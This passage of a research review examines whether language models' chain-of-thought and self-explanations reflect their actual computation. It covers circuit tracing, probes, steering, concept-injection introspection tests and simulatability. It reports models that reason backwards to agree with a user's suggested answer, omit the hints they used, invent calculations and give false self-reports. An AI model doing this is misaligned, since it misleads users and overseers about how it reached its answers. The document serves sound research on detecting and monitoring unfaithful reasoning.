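Lindsey and colleagues tested their reading of the suggested-answer problem in two ways. First, they suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made answers that begin with 8 less likely, and suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. Second, they changed the user's suggested answer without altering the activations, and Haiku's working always ended at the new suggestion. When they varied the suggestion in the square-root problem, Haiku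 still took the root of 64 to be 8 and reached the correct answer every time, with some second-guessing.

Each check covers a weakness in the other. Suppressing features can change a number simply by disrupting the model, and "moves away from 0.8" is a loose prediction. Changing the suggestion only edits the prompt, so the result doesn't depend on the replacement model or on how the features were labeled. But it can't show which step of the working the suggestion affects. For example, Haiku might have estimated the cosine as 0.76 without being influenced by the suggestion, then rounded 3.8 up to 4 to agree with the user. The graph and the suppression experiments indicate that the suggestion had its effect earlier, in the choice of 0.8.

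Editing the input alone would have shown that the suggestion determined the answer and that the working presented the answer as calculated. Tracing also shows how the model got from the suggestion to the answer. This matters for the dispute over whether a chain of thought that omits a cue is false or only incomplete. Here the working not only omits the suggestion but also presents 4 ÷ 5 as the value of a cosine.

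Tracing also adds evidence in the square root case. Changing the suggestion there did not change the answer, which in the basic test means only that nobody has found a fault. The graph provides positive evidence that the stated step took place. This evidence is weaker than for the backward working, because Lindsey and colleagues report suppression experiments only for that case.

### What the three graphs leave open

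Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find in these prompts, and they point out that an auditor often wouldn't. A feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8" is easy to recognise if one suspects that the model is working backwards from 4. However, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of suppressing them, which limits how much their expectations could have shaped the result.

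The invented calculation is the least secure of the three findings because the evidence for it is the absence of something from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues note that the method could have missed, for example, Haiku favouring certain digits because the cosine of an arbitrary number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. Haiku's answer would then still be a guess, but a better-informed one.

The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's 4. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy or to using hints played a part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes the kind of method needed to answer this question, one that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs.

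### Looking for a sign that holds across prompts

Three hand-traced examples can't show whether unfaithful reasoning generally looks different from faithful reasoning inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs that hold across prompts, which a program could use to tell the two apart, and several groups have since tried this.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions with hints. They trained probes to predict from the activations whether a model that picked the hinted option would have picked it without the hint. For two of the three kinds of hint, they removed chains of thought that contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

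Probes applied at the end of the chain of thought beat GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text, though by a smaller margin for Llama than for the other two models. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. This fits a finding by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they start writing their reasoning.

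These probes aren't yet general, because Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate one for each model, question set and kind of hint. They also don't establish which features the probes rely on or whether those features have any causal effect. A probe might succeed by detecting that the model is arguing for an option it would otherwise rate as unlikely. That would be useful for monitoring the model, but it would not show how the model produced its reasoning.

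#### Automating the graphs

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated circuit tracing for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each sentence of a chain of thought, their system picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different word would have changed what followed. It builds an attribution graph from those tokens only and condenses it into a list of numbers. It also condenses the activations of the written sentence into a list of numbers, then measures how far the two sets of numbers differ over the whole text. Training on labelled examples makes the differences larger for unfaithful texts.

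On four sets of questions, the detector was right 69% to 78% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text. A detector trained on biology questions did as well on logic questions as one trained on logic. Transfer to or from mathematics, the subject of all three traced solutions, was weak, usually less than half as good as training on the target subject.

Because training determines the size of the differences, the result shows that the graphs help predict the labels, not that unfaithful reasoning naturally departs from the internal computation. The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), in which experts marked visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text as a substitute for internal reasoning that nobody can observe. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings therefore also applies, and even a perfect detector might only reproduce how experts read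 a text.

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by training a model to be unfaithful. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to use hints without mentioning them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its chain of thought never mentioned a hint. They then applied features made for the original model to the trained one and looked for places where the features no longer reproduced the activations, since training must have added something there. They found such places, but couldn't separate reading the hint from harmless changes in format. The part specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. They also found nearly the same pattern for right and wrong hints (a correlation of 0.97) and take this as proof of a general hiding mechanism. Changes in format would produce the same similarity, so it doesn't prove that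 such a mechanism exists.

#### One kind of unfaithfulness or several?

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested generality most directly. They noticed that 69% of the texts labelled unfaithful in *FaithCoT-Bench* end in wrong answers, so a detector can score well just by spotting wrong answers. They trained one probe on texts with wrong answers and another on texts with right answers, then tested each on the other group. They also made their own examples from maths problems that models had got wrong. They gave the models a hint towards the correct answer and kept the cases where the answer changed but the working didn't mention the hint.

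The table gives their scores. A score is the chance that the probe ranks a random unfaithful text above a random faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. An asterisk marks scores distinguishable from chance. The top two rows show scores at the best layer, and the others show averages over layers.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | 0.71* | 0.62 |
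| Right answers | Right answers | 0.76 | 0.70* |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Answers changed by a hint | Wrong answers | 0.62* | 0.48 |
| Answers changed by a hint | Right answers | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Neither model had a detectable sign shared by wrong and right answers. Angdembay and colleagues think unfaithful mistakes and rationalised correct answers may be different phenomena, but they treat this as a hypothesis because their samples were small. Llama's 0.76, for example, is based on only 26 unfaithful texts.

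For the probes trained on hinted questions, the hints led to right answers, yet in Llama the probe transferred to unfaithful texts with wrong ones. When the hinted questions were about logic instead of maths, the pattern reversed, and the probe transferred in Qwen but not in Llama. Some of the training examples are also doubtful, because the models solved 59% of the maths problems when asked once more without a hint.

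Angdembay and colleagues also told seven models to justify a given answer. Probes could recognise this instructed rationalisation in all seven. But in Llama and Qwen, the two models with annotated texts to test on, the same probes failed to identify the unfaithful texts. Working backwards on instruction may therefore be a poor proxy for doing so unprompted, as Haiku did with the cosine.

#### Changing the activations instead of reading them

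If unfaithful reasoning has a common internal basis, changing that basis should make explanations more faithful across many prompts. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that faithfulness corresponds "to some extent" to particular directions in the activations, and that steering along them recovered faithful reasoning in up to 46% of cases where the chain of thought had been unfaithful.

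*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this generalises, using four kinds of cue, three sets of questions and three models. Adding such a direction reliably increased mentions of the cue only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. In that model, a direction derived from one cue worked about as well on the other cues, and a direction derived from one set of questions worked on the others. With a professor's opinion as the cue on MMLU, the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the cued option about as often as before (35% of the time, compared with 32%), so the direction hadn't simply made it follow more cues.

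This is the best evidence so far for a general conclusion, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a cue isn't enough to make the reasoning faithful. Their test also couldn't have detected Haiku's false claim to have used a calculator, because that prompt contained no cue to mention.

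## Whether the explanation uses what caused the answer

When an explanation omits a cue that changed the answer, its text can't show whether the model used the cue while writing the explanation. If it did, a better question or some extra training might be enough to make the model mention the cue. Otherwise, the model would first have to learn to consult whatever produced the answer.

Eftekharizadeh tried to tell the two cases apart by changing activations. The experiments do not answer the question, but they show how easily such a method can seem to answer it.

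### A planted expert opinion

Four open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard with and without the opening sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is always a wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three of the models, from a baseline of about 22%, and by 30 points in the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B.

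The prompt then continues "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model writes up to 48 tokens of post hoc explanation. Three of the models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4%.

Eftekharizadeh checked these rates by hand, and a search for missed mentions found only 8 more in 8,464 explanations. In 7 of those 8, the 48-token limit had cut off the text just before the word for the expert. The limit is a weakness of the design, because some other explanations might also have mentioned the expert if they had been longer.

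The prompt always states that the model chose X, even when it had resisted the cue and chosen another answer. In those cases, the model is justifying an answer it never gave. Qwen3-8B credited the expert in 16.7% of those explanations, but in only 3.1% of its explanations when it had followed the cue. Most of its mentions of the expert therefore don't describe its own decision.

### Three kinds of internal evidence

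The expert's sentence is still in the prompt when the model writes its explanation, so the activations are bound to contain information about it. Eftekharizadeh says the explanation *causally uses* this cue only if it changes according to which option the expert named, and by more than it changes under a matching disturbance unrelated to that option. In Darade and Thorat's small models, information could be present without being used, since a probe could read a value at a token from which that value never reached the answer.

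Researchers usually argue that an explanation uses what caused the answer by tracing an effect to a few parts of the model, copying activations from one run to another, or finding a direction in the activations that predicts the cue. Eftekharizadeh objects that each method can give a positive result when the cue's content is irrelevant. Each method therefore needs its own control, which keeps as much of the procedure as possible but removes the cue's identity.

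#### Tracing the effect to parts of the model

In *attribution*, a researcher disables or swaps the model's parts one at a time and checks whether a few of them account for most of the cue's effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, with a different cue, 24 of the model's 476 parts recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random parts of the same kind from the same layers.

The ratio for the explanation was 2.42, nearly as good, but parts that a model needs to write any fluent text will also score well on this measure. Eftekharizadeh therefore required the ratio to reach 2 on a separate set of questions and the effect to be at least twice its spread. The ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 times its spread, so the test did not confirm the apparent concentration.

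#### Copying activations between runs

Eftekharizadeh used activation patching to copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that writes the explanation. This moved the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as rewriting the prompt so that the expert names a different wrong option, X′. On its own, this suggests that the explanation uses information from the run that produced the answer.

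Eftekharizadeh then copied activations from a run in which the expert had named X′, and the explanation moved by 0.189. The two numbers can be split into a part that any copied activations would produce and a part that depends on the option:

- generic part: (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19
- part specific to the cue: (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Nearly all of the effect was generic and came from a misalignment that placed activations for words in the cue on words in the question. The corrected version used a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert reaches no conclusion. The difference between the two sources was then −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). Eftekharizadeh describes the generic part as clearly nonzero even after the correction, but its interval (−0.050 to 0.035) includes zero. When the expert recommended an option that didn't exist, the generic part was about ten times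 as large, but the effect still didn't depend on the option.

Eftekharizadeh ran the patching on only 40 questions and dropped both patching and attribution before the final tests. The two results are good evidence that uncontrolled effects can mislead, but weak evidence about what models do when they explain themselves.

### A direction that predicts the cue

The main test looks for the cue's option in the activations and then changes it there. The expert can name any of up to seven options, and Eftekharizadeh assumes that each one adds its own pattern of numbers to the activations. Let d be the difference between a model's activations when the expert names X′ and when the expert names X, for the same question. Then

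d = β(X′) − β(X) + noise,

where β(X) is the pattern for option X. The subtraction removes whatever is specific to the question. Fitting many such differences gives an estimate of every pattern, and for a new question the direction v is the estimated β(X′) − β(X), scaled to length 1. The R² is the share of the differences that the fitted patterns predict on questions left out of the fitting. It was at least 0.94 in all four models, so information about the expert's choice was clearly present.

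To test whether the explanation uses the direction v, Eftekharizadeh edits the activations h at the token where the model gives its answer, which the model can attend to while it writes the explanation. One edit erases the direction by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where h·v measures how far h extends along v. If h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), this would leave (0, 4). The other edit replaces h's component along v with the value it has when the expert names X′.

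The outcome is the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. Let p be the probabilities of all possible first words when the expert names X, p′ the probabilities when the expert names X′, p* the probabilities after the edit, and u = log p′ − log p. The effect is

[(p* − p)·u] / [(p′ − p)·u],

which is on the same scale from 0 to 1. If only two words were possible, and the first had a probability of 60% under X and 40% under X′, an edit that lowered it to 59% would score 0.05.

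Eftekharizadeh repeats both edits with two control directions. One is random, with a spread typical of the model's activations. The other comes from the same fitting procedure, run after randomly relabelling the options for each question. To pass, the cue's direction must have an effect distinguishable from zero, and a control must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules in advance and analysed each final set of questions once.

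The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of changing the expert's option in the prompt. An asterisk marks effects distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Rise in answers matching the cue | Explanations crediting the expert | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 0.938 | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.955 | 0.28%* | 0.00% |
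| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 0.972 | 0.00% | 0.01%* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | 0.941 | −0.06% | 0.05%* |

There was no effect to explain in Qwen3-1.7B. The only detectable effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01%, and it failed the rule.

#### The strongest case

A researcher who used only the random control could have reported that Llama-3.2-3B's explanation uses the cue. The direction predicts the cue with an R² of 0.95, and erasing the direction has the largest effect in the study. That effect reliably exceeds those of the random control, which are small and have the opposite sign.

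But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, depending on the random draw. It removed about as much of the activations as the real direction did, so a larger edit doesn't explain its effect.

The scrambled control may be stricter than it sounds. Eftekharizadeh fits the scrambled direction to the same activation differences as the real one, and those differences consist almost entirely of the options' patterns. The scrambled direction is therefore a mixture of real patterns under the wrong labels. Erasing it probably removes some information about the cue, which would account for part of the control's effect. Eftekharizadeh concedes only that scrambling also changes which options the procedure compares with each other, so the control is a stress test and doesn't isolate the cue's identity. Even so, the real direction's effect was reliably larger than the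 scrambled one's in two of the three random draws.

The effect is 0.28% of what changing the prompt achieves, however one interprets the control. That is weak evidence for causal use, but it's also weak evidence against it, because the expert's sentence stays in the prompt during the edit. The model can reread that sentence while it explains, and editing a single token doesn't prevent this. The study also edits an early layer, where the cue is easiest to predict. Eftekharizadeh points out that information in this layer is closest to the original words, and that this may not be where the model uses it.

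#### The one pass

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three models, passed the test for replacing the direction. The effect was tiny, but it exceeded both controls in all three random draws, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of it.

The pass has a confound, because two directions of length 1 can produce edits of different sizes. In the example with h = (3, 4), erasing along (1, 0) removes 3, while erasing along (0, 1) removes 4. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the cue's direction changed the activations about three times as much as replacing the scrambled one, and about twelve times as much as replacing the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, which is only a rough assumption, a scrambled direction with edits as large as the cue's would have reproduced between 40% and 65% of the effect, which is near or above the limit of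 one half.

The comparison also changes both the expert's choice and whether the expert agrees with the answer, because the answer stays fixed at X when the expert's choice moves to X′. The explanation might respond to the disagreement, regardless of which option the expert now favours. This problem applies to every effect in the study.

An earlier result for the same model shows why it matters to fix the analysis in advance. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.18% on a preliminary set of questions, with an interval that excluded zero, but on the final set the effect was −0.06%, indistinguishable from zero.

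#### "Not established"

Eftekharizadeh treats passing the control as a necessary condition for causal use, but showing causal use also requires equal edits and a clean comparison. When a direction fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal use is "not established" for that edit at that place in the model. The explanation might still depend on the cue through another layer, through several tokens at once, or in a form that no single direction captures.

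This rule is right for these data. Changing the expert's option in the prompt slightly shifts the model's predictions for the explanation, and the scale depends on that shift. Since the answer stays the same, the explanation must depend on the expert's sentence in some way. It is still unclear whether it depends on the option or only on the disagreement, and whether the model uses the state that produced its answer or rereads the prompt.

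### A word the model did not choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's statements about itself can depend on its earlier activations. Anthropic released the study in October 2025, with a summary titled *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The study addresses whether a model meant to give an answer, which is a simpler question than why it gave that answer.

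The prompt shows a Claude model a sentence, such as one about a painting on a wall, and asks which word comes to mind. The researcher then writes the model's reply for it, using a random, unrelated word such as "bread". Text inserted into a model's reply this way is called a *prefill*. When the researcher asks whether the model meant to say the word or said it by accident, the model typically says it was an accident.

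The model could reach that verdict from the text alone, since bread has nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether the activations also matter, Lindsey used *concept injection*, which adds a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations. For "bread", the pattern is the model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", minus its average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations for the sentence without changing the text of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant to use the word.

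Lindsey ran the experiment on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with three checks:

- Injecting the pattern for some other random word was the comparison for any disturbance of the activations, and the fall in disavowals depended on a match with the prefilled word.
- Injecting the matching pattern after the prefill, while the model read the question about its intention, did not produce a similar effect.
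- Asking the model to repeat the sentence checked that the injection had not simply overwritten its reading of the text.

The random-word check is the kind of control that Eftekharizadeh asks for. It uses a pattern made by the same procedure but for the wrong word, and the edits are probably of similar size on average because the patterns all come from one set of words.

The effect was greatest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the newest models tested, and smaller in many of the others. Lindsey compared the models using the best combination of layer and injection strength for each, which tends to exaggerate an effect. In Opus 4.1, however, the fall in disavowals appeared over a range of layers, so a lucky choice of layer is unlikely to explain all of it.

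It is less clear what the model consulted. Lindsey interprets the result as the model comparing the word with its earlier "intentions", meaning its stored predictions of what it would say. But the injection changed the activations for the sentence, so the model could have used them to work out afresh which word the sentence brings to mind, found that "bread" fits, and accepted the word without consulting any stored prediction. Lindsey acknowledges that there is a spectrum between recomputing from the raw text and looking up an intention.

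On either interpretation, the self-report depended on activations from before the reply. It was also false, because the researcher had written the word. The model invented a reason why "bread" had come to mind, and in one published example it then found that reason strange and backed away from it. A report can therefore use the model's earlier states and still be unfaithful, so showing that an explanation uses those states would not be enough to show that it is correct.

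### Detecting an injected concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, did so before the concept had appeared in its text, and stayed coherent. The third condition excludes cases where a model notices that it is writing about oceans and infers that "ocean" was injected.

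At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the commercial models claimed to detect anything. At low strengths the model often failed to detect the concept, and at high strengths the concept dominated its text. Sometimes the model denied an injection in text that showed the concept's influence. In one response, it reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

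Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, it must not rely on reading the model's own output, and it must come from an internal representation of that state rather than directly from the state itself. The experiment addresses the first three fairly directly but gives only indirect evidence for the fourth, which is that being more likely to say "ocean" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes, I detect something".

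One alternative explanation is that an injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that, in yes-or-no versions of the experiment, a general shift in the model's output scores can fully explain the apparent success. The paper also reports that, on a harder task, Llama 3.1 8B could tell which of ten sentences had been disturbed, and compare the strengths of two injections, far better than chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer.

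Lindsey had tested for a general shift toward answering yes by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of yes answers didn't rise. Asking only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" was much less reliable. Injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept, so counting yes answers would have greatly overstated how often it did.

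#### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large open models. These models could also detect that something was wrong, but often couldn't say what. When they guessed wrong, they named common, concrete words such as "apple". In Lindsey's study, a version of Opus 4 with different training sometimes reported injections that had not happened, and "apple" was one of its two most frequent guesses.

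For explanations, naming the right concept matters more than the detection rate, because an explanation has to name what influenced the answer. Detecting some influence and then guessing what it was is not much use. Lindsey's 20% counts only cases where the model named the right concept, so Opus 4.1 could sometimes do this. But Lindsey considers the naming unremarkable, because a model with an injected concept tends to talk about that concept anyway, and thinks the part that needs explaining is how the model notices the injection.

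In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what it shows when a model notices an injection. They accept that injection tests *privileged access*, information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. But in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow beyond a threshold could therefore do well without representing anything about itself.

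Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept and nobody alters the activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the prompt's influence. They conclude that the models' reports track whether something is unusual, not whether someone has altered the activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's model, which isn't available outside Anthropic in the form the test requires.

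This is a serious objection to the claim that models monitor their own states, but it matters less for explanations, because in ordinary use nobody injects anything and influences come from the prompt or from training. A report that "something about bread is affecting my answer" would be useful even if the model misjudged where the influence came from. The harder problem is still the one Lederman and Mahowald found, that the model may not identify bread as the influence.

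Singh and colleagues also used scrambled labels to re-examine an earlier positive result by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, a probe sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Ji-An and colleagues had trained the probe to recognise descriptions of unethical acts, so the model could have succeeded by judging whether each sentence described one. Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly assigned labels, so that the groups still depended on the activations but could no longer be inferred by reading the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

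#### A check that runs only when asked

Later work has supported the basic detection result and begun to look for its mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Detection worked best when the model was acting in the assistant role it had learned in post-training. Lindsey had likewise found no net success in models without post-training. According to the related-work section of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy, though such training may give models a new ability instead of revealing one they already had.

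G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, also studied prefilled replies, using open models. They measured *entropy*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by themselves and some by the other four. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text, so models respond differently to their own words even when nobody asks who wrote them. In a separate test, models could also say that someone had prefilled a reply.

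These two abilities rely on different mechanisms. G. and Lindsey report that the mechanism behind the explicit verdict starts only when the model needs it, just before it gives the verdict. The wording of the question may therefore affect whether an explanation draws on the model's earlier states. A model asked whether it meant to say a word has to compare the word with what came before it. Eftekharizadeh's prompt, "Why did you choose (X)? Because", takes the choice for granted, and the model can complete it with any argument for X.

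## Whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

Few users can change a model's activations, but anyone can test its explanation by asking it related questions. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should help a reader predict the answers. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to related questions. They imagine a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, which can be checked by asking it. In a real case, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Muslim-majority countries. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it said no.

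The researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation. Where the explanation allowed it, people then worked out how GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would answer. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, they were right about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more plausible did not predict the answers any better (correlation 0.012), although the people who rated plausibility agreed with each other moderately (0.388).

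The 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would predict the answers with no explanation, and readers might have guessed many of them anyway. They did show that the content of an explanation matters. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, the predictions were right only 38% of the time, compared with 83% for its normal explanations.

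### Eighteen models, with and without their explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that baseline. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets contain records about people, which the models use to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee will resign, whether someone earns over $50,000, and whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The seventh contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups.

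The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second question from the same dataset. For the six sets of records, it differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another model, the *predictor*, sees the first question, the answer to it and the second question, and guesses how the first model will answer the second question. It also makes a guess with the explanation in view.
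4. The researchers compare both guesses with the first model's actual answer to the second question.

Whether the diagnosis is medically correct doesn't affect the score. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset, and averaged the results of five predictors. The researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so the results aren't limited to post hoc explanations.

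If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the share of guesses that were wrong without the explanations, so NSG is the net fraction of those errors that the explanations remove. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right on about 740 of every 1,000 questions without the explanations and 814 with them. The explanations therefore removed 74 of 260 errors, an NSG of about 28%. This is a net figure because an explanation can also turn a correct guess into a wrong one. An NSG of 0 means the explanations made no difference overall, and a negative NSG means they made the guesses worse.

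The table shows ten of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
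| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The highest NSG was 36.5%, for Gemma 3 4B, which still left nearly two-thirds of the predictors' errors. Only a minority of the errors are unavoidable because a model's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always gave a model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

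In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more predictive explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. NSG rose during post-training in Olmo 3, an open model tested at successive stages of training.

NSG varied widely with the subject of the questions. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on those dilemmas, so predictors did considerably better without its explanations. A smaller test on questions about social stereotypes gave 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The positive average therefore depends a good deal on the choice of mostly medical and financial data. Explanations of moral and social judgments, which people may most want to check, were much less informative.

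### Who is predicting

NSG also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, all five predictors overestimated how often a model's answer would change. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time. With explanations, this fell to 18.2%. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three.

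Mayne and colleagues see this as a useful correction of the predictors' bias. It also suggests that an explanation could improve predictions just by arguing firmly for the original answer, which could lead a predictor to expect the same answer again. That prediction would often be right, even if the predictor learned nothing about how the model weighs age against cholesterol.

Explanations may help people predict a model's answers much less than they help language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions with and without its explanations. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.21 without them and 4.38 with them.

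The two-point gain in accuracy could be chance with so few participants, but the rise in confidence is large. One participant noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a plausible detail can mislead a reader when it doesn't determine the model's next answer.

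In that study, language models in the same role gained more from the explanations, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. They matched the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time. Results from model predictors are therefore weak evidence that explanations help people. These results are more relevant to automated monitoring, where another model would read the explanations.

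All these studies used questions with a small set of possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the idea to longer texts such as summaries. An observer uses the explanation to predict what information the model will include, and the test is whether that information appears in the output.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible argument that a patient has heart disease mentions facts that might matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the three strongest models in each family and excluded predictors related to either the model under test or the model that supplied the explanation.

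| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee having joined recently, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers to the second question, which described an employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors guessed a model's second answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

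Models' own explanations did better in all five families, and none of the differences looks like chance. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access. Reasoning models may get some of their advantage from repeating what they wrote in their chain of thought, which the other model wasn't given. But this can't account for all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't write a separate chain of thought and still had a small advantage. GPT-5.2's advantage was also no smaller with its reasoning switched off.

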